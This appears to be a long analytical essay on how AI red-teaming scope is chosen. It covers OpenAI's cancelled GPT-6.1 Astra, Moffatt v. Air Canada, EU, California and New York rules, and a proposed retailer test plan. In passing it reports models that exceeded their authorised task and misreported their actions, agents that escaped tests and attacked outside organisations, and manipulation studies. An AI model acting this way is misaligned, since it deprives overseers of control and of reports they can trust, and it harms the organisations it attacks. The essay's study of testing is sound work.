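On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed to Reuters that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the results. The model was less "lazy" than before, but it fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in both respects. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it was willing to go beyond a request without asking for further directions.

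When OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, a poor result on a deception test would not normally have stopped a release. Seventeen months later, OpenAI stopped a release partly because the model had given misleading accounts of its own work. The company's promise after the GPT-4o update may have contributed to this change, but by then the Hugging Face incident had given it a more urgent reason to take such results seriously.

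The decision left OpenAI without a new product just before its developer conference, while it and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No public figure exists for the lost revenue. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so OpenAI probably went without an upgrade for two to seven weeks.

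There were also business reasons to cancel. A retailer won't keep paying for an agent that issues refunds without permission and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was already facing scrutiny over the Hugging Face breach and a model that had accessed an Australian health system. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. Another accident soon after that would have been very awkward, especially for a company about to go public.

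The cancellation is good evidence that tests for autonomy risk can stop a launch at a frontier developer. We can't infer from it whether OpenAI would accept the same delay over a harm its customers would never notice, such as a small bias spread across millions of decisions.

Stopping releases would not prevent every accident of this kind either. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but he described the "extremely high bar" as applying when it ships them to users. The prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face would never have had to meet that bar, because OpenAI had no plans to ship it.

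### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But according to another page on the site, the airline did not give this reduction after travel. Air Canada refused the claim, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

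In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, and the decision doesn't describe any testing. We therefore can't tell whether Air Canada skipped the relevant test, ran it badly, or saw the fault and ignored it, or whether it put profit first.

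The test would have been simple and would not have required a chemist or a long statistical study. Someone could have asked the chatbot about each fare rule and compared its answers with the written policy. A company worried only about lawsuits would have had good reason to do this, and its customers would have benefited just as much.

Even so, the threat of lawsuits gives a company only a weak reason to run such a test. Suppose 1,000 customers received the same wrong answer and lost 650 dollars each. If five of them brought a claim and won 812 dollars each, the company would pay 4,060 dollars. A test that cost 10,000 dollars could prevent the customers' 650,000 dollars in losses, but it would not be worthwhile for a company that considered only its legal bills.

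Fear of bad publicity could change that calculation. The Air Canada decision received news coverage around the world, and a company that expects such coverage may run the test even though few customers will sue. Concern for the brand then makes up for weak liability and protects the public, but it would do little about harm that nobody could trace to the company.

### How cases become public

OpenAI appears most often in these examples partly because it published long accounts of two of its failures. A developer that kept its failures private would be missing from the list, so these cases are not evidence of which company tests best.

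News coverage also makes testing look less effective than it is. Suppose testers catch 90 out of 100 dangerous faults before release, and reporters learn about five of the ten they missed but only one of the 90 they caught. The public then hears about five failures and one success. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision became public when the Wall Street Journal reported it, but if a developer finds a similar fault early in training and corrects it, outsiders may never hear about it.

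The failures that reporters do learn about tend to be the easiest to demonstrate. A screenshot can show a sycophantic reply or the advice that Moffatt received, but not unequal refunds, so a collection of well-known cases will contain too few societal harms of that sort.

Incident databases built from news reports share these distortions and can add others. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards, reports that OpenAI paused development after tests found dangerous abilities. Counting every entry as a failure would wrongly include this precaution.

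None of the four cases involves mass casualties, but their absence is weak evidence of how well companies test for that risk. In the earlier invented example, the chance that one retailer's agent would contribute to a mass-casualty attack was one in 100,000 per year, before any work by the developer. With 1,000 such retailers and no testing at all, there would still be a 99% chance of a year without such an attack.

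A fairer sample would include every model that a company released or abandoned in a given year, not just the cases that made headlines. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update explains the tests and the decision for one launch. Nobody appears to have published the same information for a full year of launches at any developer or deployer.

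## What changes when law or outside evaluators set the threat model

If a company ignores a harm because that harm costs it nothing, a law that makes the harm expensive should change what the company tests. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws on severe AI risks since 2024, so we can compare developers' policies before and after. We can also compare companies with government institutes and other outside evaluators, which don't sell chatbots. If these evaluators leave out the same harms as companies do, business motives can't be the whole explanation.

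### The harms that the laws name

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which came out in final form on 10 July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as voluntary. Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta still has to obey the Act.

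The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on severe risks. Signatories must always assess whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, become impossible for people to direct or shut down, make large cyberattacks easier, or enable harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

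Signatories must also search for further risks, starting from a broad list that includes discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, public mental health and concentration of power. They keep a risk only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. The retailer's unequal refunds would be on the starting list as discrimination. But an old, cheap model could treat customers just as unequally, so the risk would probably not meet the first condition. The Code also applies to developers' models, not to products that a retailer builds with them.

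For each risk it keeps, a developer writes scenarios, runs up-to-date tests, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. A harm that is hard to score can therefore stay in the plan, whereas OpenAI's own criteria would exclude it.

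California's SB 53 is narrower. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it covers the foreseeable risk of a single incident in which a frontier model helps kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the dangerous model behaviours: giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escaping the control of the developer or user.

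| Rule | Who has to follow it | Harms | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Four named risks and a search for others | The Act's duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | About five to eight large developers | Mass casualties or $1 billion of property damage in one incident | In force since January 2026 |
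| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53 after amendments | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The estimate of five to eight companies comes from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among them. As a bill, the RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, which the Future of Privacy Forum considered a narrower standard than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing to changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The Act has not taken effect, so it could so far have changed testing only at companies preparing for it.

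These laws rank harms by their effect on the public. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists an exemption for risks that would only reduce the value of a company's shares. SB 53's damage threshold is hundreds of times lower than that of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. But the single-incident condition excludes slow, widespread harm such as unequal refunds, however large the total.

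None of the three would make an ordinary retailer test its agent. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the EU has postponed most of them to December 2027, according to a longer version of the European Commission's enforcement notice. A retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway. Since August 2026, the retailer has had to tell European customers that they are talking to an AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of doing this for most of the agents they studied.

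### What the Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission can now demand information, get access to a model for its own tests, require safeguards, fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover and have a model withdrawn. According to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers if talks are not enough.

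The European Commission's first major case may be about autonomy. In October 2026, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, but as of 6 December the Commission had not opened any. The EU AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers accidents that happen during testing. If it doesn't, an internal test like the one that harmed Hugging Face could fall outside the law.

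### Manipulation in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks

OpenAI and Google changed their policies on manipulation in opposite directions within six months of each other, just as the EU was completing its Code.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Google's framework, version 2.0, has no threshold for manipulation |
| March 2025 | The third draft of the Code comes out |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework |
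| 10 July 2025 | The final Code names harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for developers begin |
| 22 September 2025 | Google adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| 17 April 2026 | Google's version 3.1 keeps manipulation as a kind of misuse |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in a new legal framework |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |

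Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed how persuasive its models were before releasing them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ended these assessments because persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, and because many of the problems persuasion raises "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to look for influence operations among its users.

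*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes a business explanation and a technical one for the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change reasonable, because manipulation is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Neither had inside evidence of OpenAI's motive, but the technical explanation is closer to OpenAI's published criteria.

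Google's new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* confirms that Google had not set such a threshold before. The company also told Axios that it had developed new evaluations. In one described by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison without AI, a model not explicitly told to manipulate them, or a model that was. Afterwards the researchers measured changes in attitude and gave participants a chance to act on them. A team judged by its number of successful attacks would tend to avoid such a slow, expensive study.

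OpenAI returned to manipulation in a more limited way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* defines harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. But the company estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks in the Code. It also sets capability tiers for those three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

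That is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. However, the public document is a summary, and the version OpenAI must give the EU's AI Office may contain more. The AI Office discussed monitoring with signatories in July 2026, but as a possible complement to tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released after that discussion, had no pages on societal harms among the 64 counted earlier.

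### Whether the law caused the changes

For OpenAI's 2026 document, the evidence of legal influence goes beyond timing. The company wrote the document to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The document repeats the Code's phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior" and uses SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. SB 53 doesn't cover political persuasion, so the section on manipulation almost certainly comes from the EU. OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach and did not announce that persuasion had returned to it. If OpenAI had changed its mind about the danger of persuasion, we would expect the framework to change too.

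Google's case is less clear. It added its threshold ten weeks after the final Code and seven weeks after the duties began, as we would expect if the law mattered. But Google presented the addition as a result of its own research on manipulation, and a study with human participants takes time to prepare. The company may have wanted to do this work anyway and announced it when the Code made that convenient.

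OpenAI's decision in April 2025 is evidence against an upcoming law having a strong effect. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had come out a month earlier. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template based mainly on that draft, includes harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so OpenAI could have seen the requirement coming. The draft was a mixed signal, though, because some members of the European Parliament complained that it had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

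These frameworks may also change for other reasons. Companies started writing them before any of these laws applied. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023 and counts twelve. Companies also borrow from one another, as OpenAI did when it based its 2025 criteria partly on Meta's. Accidents are another possible cause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 after an unreleased model got into outside systems.

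A good comparison would need a similar developer that the law did not cover. Meta is a poor candidate because the Act applies to it whether or not it signed the Code. With two companies and no comparison group, we can be fairly confident that EU law led OpenAI to put manipulation back into its documents, but much less confident that it changed how much testing either company did.

More testing has not obviously reduced the risk of manipulation from Google's models. Emmerson and colleagues assessed nine developers on the Systemic Risk Index, and seven scored lower on manipulation than on any of the Code's other three risks. Google scored 37 out of 100 on manipulation, and OpenAI scored 55. However, some of the tests behind these scores concern flattery and product promotion, which have little to do with the mass campaigns in the Code's definition.

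### Government institutes and public exercises

The UK and US government institutes have no brand to protect, but their mandates also leave out much societal harm. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, with instructions to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Both institutes followed these priorities when they examined GPT-5.

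Governments have good reasons to specialise in this way. According to OpenAI's legal framework, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information, so no company could do that work alone. The UK institute has also interpreted its mandate broadly enough to run large experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. But neither institute is likely to test whether an agent treats customers unequally. If a developer tests for weapons risks and then invites a government team to do the same, the weapons testing improves but discrimination gets no more attention.

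The companies also keep some control over what these institutes can examine. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised the UK institute's ability to hire technical experts but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. It therefore depends largely on developers' cooperation for early access to models. The Code, by contrast, requires independent outside evaluations unless a model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

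Public red teaming has nearly the opposite focus. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three exercises from late 2024, all of which Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit where several of them work, helped to run. In the first, part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 457 people tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. Spoilers may be a useful stand-in for other information that a system should keep secret, but none of these scenarios is close to a catastrophe, and a company could have chosen all three to protect its own products.

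The organisers held the second exercise at a cybersecurity conference and chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the first. The red teamers attacked office software from four companies, using six risk categories taken from government guidance. The companies had applied to take part, so the sample excluded software whose makers preferred not to expose it.

In the third exercise, which comes closest to the retailer's neglected problem, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its partners looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. People who write in those languages can recognise an insult or a false assumption that an English-speaking team would miss. Kennedy and colleagues report that the results helped in building new benchmarks, so one exercise could improve many later tests. Even so, testers can find a biased reply this way much more easily than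 they can find unequal refunds.

Changing who chooses the tests changes which harms get attention, but it doesn't guarantee that harms will be ranked by their total effect on the public. Security agencies look for threats to the state, and public exercises look for failures that ordinary people can produce and recognise. The two could complement each other well, but someone would have to identify the harms that neither covered.

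### Insurers and certifiers

Insurance could influence the deployers that these laws don't cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can refuse to pay when a customer's chatbot causes a loss, which gives the customer more reason to prevent such losses.

Suppose wrong advice from the retailer's agent has a one-in-ten chance each year of costing the retailer $3 million, of which insurance would cover $2.5 million. Leaving premiums aside, the retailer's expected annual loss is $50,000 with that coverage and $300,000 if the policy excludes it, so the exclusion gives the retailer six times as much financial reason to test for wrong advice. But unequal refunds would still cost the retailer nothing, and it still couldn't lose more than it owns from a mass-casualty attack.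 Exclusions therefore give companies more reason to test for risks they already treat as business risks, but add few new ones.

An insurer that covers AI has a slightly wider interest than a single retailer, because one fault in a shared model could lead to claims from a thousand retailers at once. The insurer therefore has reason to ask about the developer's safeguards even when no single retailer would bother. However, it would still count only the losses its policies cover.

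Certification may do more to widen tests. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Much of it covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability and accountability, which business customers already worry about. Another part, on society, covers the misuse of agents for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction. A retailer that wants the certificate therefore has to consider catastrophic misuse, a risk that Microsoft's scan for customers has no category for.

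The society part of the standard doesn't cover lost jobs or environmental damage. The standard treats bias mainly as one kind of harmful output, so a company could pass without comparing how thousands of customers fared. A deployer might also satisfy the weapons requirement by pointing to the developer's safeguards, which could be sensible but would not add a test. Nobody appears to have published a deployer's test plans from before and after certification, so certification's effect on testing is unknown.

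### The risk of box-ticking

Critics of such rules argue that they produce paperwork instead of better tests. OpenAI's section on manipulation is a good example, since it names the risk that the EU requires it to address but sets no tiers for it. A very precise rule can also fail by narrowing the search to whatever it lists, like the forbidden keywords in the study by Ren and colleagues.

The Code's drafters seem to have anticipated both problems. The third draft dropped numerical performance targets, and the final version requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and evaluators who know the field as well as the technology. After a model's release, developers must also give independent evaluators free access, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This could help with a problem that red teamers described to Singh and colleagues.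 Some had kept quiet about faults because of confidentiality agreements.

Developers may still give outside evaluators less time than the Code suggests. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, of which at most 15 were business days. This doesn't prove a breach, because the Code's figure is an example and an experienced team may not need time to design new tests, but it suggests that launch schedules still limit outside testing after the law has taken effect.

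SB 53 leaves more to the company, because each large developer writes and publishes its own framework. California can penalise the developer for breaking the law's requirements. A developer that expects its promises to be used against it may make fewer of them or word them vaguely.

Rules could also crowd out work on risks they don't name. If the law names four risks and a developer has a fixed number of specialists, the developer might move staff from studying users' emotional reliance to testing for the named four. The Code's wider search is supposed to prevent this, but a regulator can check four named risks much more easily than it can judge whether a search was thorough.

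Still, outsiders can check what companies publish. People outside OpenAI can see that manipulation has no tiers because the company published its legal framework, and the AI Office now has the power to ask why it has none.

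## Building one test plan that covers both kinds of harm

The new laws on severe AI risk don't cover ordinary deployers, so a retailer that wants its testing to protect outsiders has to write that aim into its own plan. Much of the practical advice on how to do so comes from two documents. The Generative AI Profile in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, lists twelve risks and suggests ways to manage them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, by Majumdar and colleagues, argues that teams should examine the whole system, from conception to retirement, as well as the model inside it. Neither document reports a trial in which companies that took the advice found more harm than companies that didn't.

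NIST's twelve risks include weapons information, bias and environmental damage as well as leaks and false statements, so a company that starts from this list will consider more public harms than one that starts from the tests a typical scanner offers. But NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, and none of the twelve is an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. A retailer whose agent can delete records should add that risk. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising its first version, according to the agency's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

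### Dividing 400 hours

Suppose the retailer in the earlier invented example pays for 400 hours of testing to cover the five risks. If it divides the hours in proportion to its own expected losses, data leaks would get 235 hours, offensive replies 94 and wrong advice 71. Help with a mass-casualty attack would get 42 seconds, and diffuse harm to users would get no time. One remedy is to reserve some of the time, say 100 hours, for harms that fall mostly on outsiders and divide the other 300 as before.

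| Risk | Hours by expected company loss | Hours with 100 reserved | Hours by expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 235 | 176 | 94 |
| Offensive reply | 94 | 71 | 2 |
| Wrong advice | 71 | 53 | 23 |
| Help to a mass-casualty attack | 0 | 40 | 47 |
| Diffuse harm to users | 0 | 60 | 234 |

Testers would spend the 40 hours checking that the model's safeguards still work in the finished product, with the retailer's instructions and tools added, in several languages and over long conversations. They would not repeat the developer's work on weapons. If the developer has removed 99% of the attack risk, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the retailer's changes have undone this, finding and repairing the fault would be worth about $99,000 a year to the public on average.

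Testers would spend most of the other 60 hours comparing refunds. If the agent approves 60% of claims in English and 55% of equivalent claims in another language, testers need about 1,500 conversations in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Software can run those conversations, so staff can spend their time writing equivalent claims and finding the cause of any difference.

In exchange, the retailer spends 59 fewer hours testing for leaks, 23 fewer on offensive replies and 18 fewer on wrong advice. If each of those risks rises by a tenth as a result, the retailer's expected losses rise by $170,000 a year, and the total harm from the three risks rises by $254,000. Even if the weapons check achieves nothing, total harm still falls if the refund work removes just over 5% of the $5 million in diffuse harm. That seems achievable if the cause is a rule the retailer can change,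 but less so if nobody can find the cause. Either way, the retailer bears a cost and gets none of the benefit.

The 25% share is a judgement, and no study supports it over 10% or 40%. Dividing the hours in proportion to expected total harm would give the two neglected risks 281 hours, or 70%, but this depends on the uncertain attack probability and assumes an hour of testing is equally effective against every risk. A quarter of the hours is enough to run both checks while keeping three-quarters of the testing that protects the company. After the first round, the retailer could adjust the share based on what the testers find.

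The retailer also needs a rule for which tests can use the reserved hours, because leaks hurt customers too and a team could fill the hours with more leak tests. The retailer could limit those hours to harms where it would bear less than a tenth of the loss. In this example, that excludes leaks and wrong advice, where the retailer bears at least half.

A finance director may reasonably object that companies fund testing only because they fear losses. In *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST encourages organisations to describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can weigh them against other risks. A manager who asks for tests that bring the company no return may get nothing. It might be easier to ask for 500 hours, which would keep the original 235, 94 and 71 hours and add the reserved 100. At $150 an hour, the addition would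 cost $15,000, less than 1% of the retailer's expected annual losses.

There may be no time for extra testing before a launch, though, and a business case won't justify the refund checks. The retailer could set the size of the budget based on its own expected losses, then use a separate rule to divide it.

### Two scores for every finding

How a company divides its testing hours affects what testers find, but the company still has to choose which findings to fix first. It could give each finding one score for company loss and another for public harm.

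The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2022), uses a similar method to decide how urgently organisations should fix software flaws. Analysts rate how much essential work depends on the affected software (minimal, support or essential) and how badly an attack could hurt people (minimal, material or irreversible). The combined rating is high if either rating is at its top level, low if both are minimal, and medium otherwise. A flaw that could kill several people therefore rates high even if no organisation's essential work depends on the software.

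Averaging the scores for company loss and public harm would work less well. On a scale from 1 to 5, a weapons finding might score 1 for company loss and 5 for public harm, while a rude reply might score 4 and 2. Both would average 3, even though only the weapons finding could lead to mass casualties.

The retailer could not copy CISA's definitions unchanged. Under those definitions, financial harm is material if it would probably bankrupt several people, but unequal refunds might cost thousands of customers $20 each without bankrupting anyone. The public-harm score would be minimal, and the retailer would overlook the same harm again. It needs a scale based on the total loss as well as the worst loss to any one person.

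People can also game the scores. A product manager who wants to launch has a reason to argue that a finding is harmless to the public. Fixed definitions help prevent this. CERT/CC, a security centre that publishes guidance on the method CISA uses, accepts that teams may have different priorities but advises them to keep the definitions the same. A manager who disagrees with a result would then have to argue openly for a different priority.

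The order of scoring can help too. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the testing company Scale AI scores each conversation twice, once for what the user asked for and once for how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. Graders score the request before reading the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent. Similarly, the retailer could have someone outside the product team score public harm without seeing the company-loss score.

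Some findings will be impossible to score with any confidence. CISA doesn't allow "unknown" as a rating. Its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which works only if they have reliable records. There are hardly any records of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks, so a guess of "minimal" would look like a measured result. NIST instead asks companies to document the risks they can't measure and explain why. That rule is better here, provided the retailer names someone to resolve each unknown by a set date. Otherwise, the retailer could use "unknown" to avoid dealing with unwelcome findings.

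### A written handover from the developer

The plan gives weapons only 40 hours because it assumes that the developer has done the specialist work. The two companies should put that assumption in writing. An agreement might divide the tests like this:

| Risk | The developer tests | The retailer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Whether the model gives useful help, with specialists judging its answers | Whether the finished agent still refuses |
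| Harmful actions by the agent | Whether the model respects limits and reports its actions honestly | Whether it can delete records or pay refunds without approval |
| Data leaks | Whether the model reveals private training data | Whether one customer can get another's records |
| Unequal treatment | Whether the quality of answers varies by language | Whether refunds vary between groups of customers |

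The agreement should also name the model version, the safeguards active during the developer's tests, and the changes that would make the results out of date. Fine-tuning is one such change, and NIST advises companies to re-evaluate any third-party model they have fine-tuned. NIST also suggests contract clauses that let a buyer evaluate a supplier's processes, require notice of serious incidents, and state who is responsible when a system changes.

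A single retailer has little chance of negotiating such clauses with a frontier developer. The developer could more realistically publish one handover sheet for all its customers. This would take little work, since the developer already has the results, but its lawyers might worry that a precise list of untested risks would help someone suing the company.

Small companies may say they lack the expertise even for their own column. When CISA released its guide, Eric Goldstein, an official at the agency, said that smaller organisations "struggle with understanding where to start and how to allocate limited resources", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Releases SSVC Guide to Help Companies Prioritize Vulnerabilities*. A good handover removes part of this difficulty by including a set of dangerous requests, supplied by the developer, that the agent should refuse. The retailer doesn't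 need a chemist to run these tests, because anyone can recognise a refusal, and it can send any other reply to the developer's specialists. The developer would have to keep changing the requests, since a model trained on a fixed set could pass the check and still fail on new ones.

Small companies could also share testers. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing hubs that would bring together experts from universities, industry and civil society. If 50 retailers each contributed their 40 hours, the total of 2,000 hours would equal about one year of a specialist's work. The specialist could test a platform they all use, but each retailer would still have to test the tools it had added.

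A retailer that runs an open-weight model, without the developer's filters, needs to do more. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks to six models. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave harmful and usable answers to 44% of the requests, while every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%. Forty hours might be enough for such a retailer to find the problem but not to fix it.

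If the retailer finds a way round the model's safeguards, it should also tell the developer, because other customers probably have the same weakness. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a shared reporting system in which companies subscribe to reports about the models they make or use, and testers who act in good faith have legal protection. They admit that this requires coordination between organisations, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to AI because its behaviour is less predictable.

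### Leaving room in the brief, then publishing it

The brief is probably the easiest part of the plan to improve, and the retailer could rewrite it in an afternoon. Simulations suggest that its wording affects which attacks succeed, and Feffer and colleagues point out that rewriting it takes almost no work compared with building a stronger attacker.

No list can include a harm that nobody has thought of, so part of the brief should be left open. The retailer could leave the last tenth of the hours for each risk unassigned, about 40 hours in all, and ask testers to report only problems that the list doesn't cover. Without that condition, they might spend the time collecting more rude replies. Testers also need to know what the agent is for and who uses it. Most of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed looked for bad behaviours, "as many as possible", with little regard for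 the setting in which people would use the model.

Open testing achieves little if nobody uses the results to change the plan. One developer says its red teamers provide early insights into dangerous capabilities. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that developer zero for bringing red-team findings into its risk modelling, because the developer's framework doesn't explain how this would happen. The retailer's plan should specify who can add a new harm to the list and how soon testers will look for it.

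NIST asks companies to keep a record of the instructions they give red teamers. Feffer and colleagues argue that companies should also disclose them, because nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers tried to do. Disclosure would guard against false assurance. If the retailer reported 400 hours of testing and no serious problems, a reader could check whether anyone had compared refunds.

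Publishing a brief may show attackers which weaknesses to try, and it gives critics a list of what the company chose not to test. When the full text would be dangerous to publish, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing its main features instead, such as how specific it was, how much time testers had and whether they received examples. The retailer could fit this description on one page, along with the hours for each risk and the risks it could not measure. If many companies published their hours from before and after a change in priorities, researchers could check whether tests for business harms replace other tests.

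### People who can change the scope

A published brief can still be narrow. NIST advises companies to check that a model's testers were not directly involved in developing it, but independent testers who are given a fixed list of brand harms will mostly find those. Someone outside the product team also needs the authority to change the list.

Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. Majumdar and colleagues recount that Israeli intelligence afterwards set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra*, "the opposite side", to challenge prevailing assumptions. They want AI red teams to do something similar before anyone builds the system. At that stage, a team can ask whether the product needs AI at all, what new problems it might create and what it must never be allowed to do. The retailer might discover that an ordinary web form handles refunds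 well enough, which few managers would want to hear in the week before launch.

The outsiders do not need to be AI experts. Call-centre staff know which customers struggle to get refunds, and customers who write in a second language may raise a problem that engineers never notice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues similarly want experts in a field to help define and check that field's categories of risk. The retailer could let a small panel of staff, customers and a consumer group decide how to spend 20 of the 60 hours on diffuse harm, without the product manager's approval.

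The panel would require money and time, and its members might prefer vivid harms to large ones. It could also become a formality, especially if the retailer chooses only friendly members. The evidence that outsiders improve the scope is mostly argument and example, so 20 hours is sensible for a first attempt.

### Slow harms need other methods

Even with a broad scope, red teaming mainly shows that a system can fail. It is much less useful for learning how often the system fails in ordinary use, or what happens to people over the following two years. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a system's immediate outputs, such as a false answer, from later effects, such as changes in people's habits or jobs. They argue that tests of single replies can't measure the later effects. NIST's profile makes a similar point about tests before release, but the two sources aren't independent, because Reva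 Schwartz helped lead the working group behind the profile.

Monitoring is the best method for harms that appear in a company's own records. The retailer could compare refund rates by language every month to catch any gap that opens after a model update. Majumdar and colleagues say that many organisations track basic technical measures but miss gradual changes in bias. Language is fairly easy to track because the messages show it. Disability and ethnicity are harder, since a retailer usually has no record of them and customers may not want it to collect one.

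User studies can show how people respond to a system. In the field tests that Schwartz and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of people to different versions of a system, which they use over days or weeks. The retailer could assign some customers to the agent and others to human staff, then measure how many in each group receive a refund they are owed. This might reveal that the agent's polite but confusing replies lead people to give up, which testers could not see from any single reply. Such studies are slow and expensive. A small retailer might manage a survey, while a developer with hundreds of millions of users could afford the full experiment.

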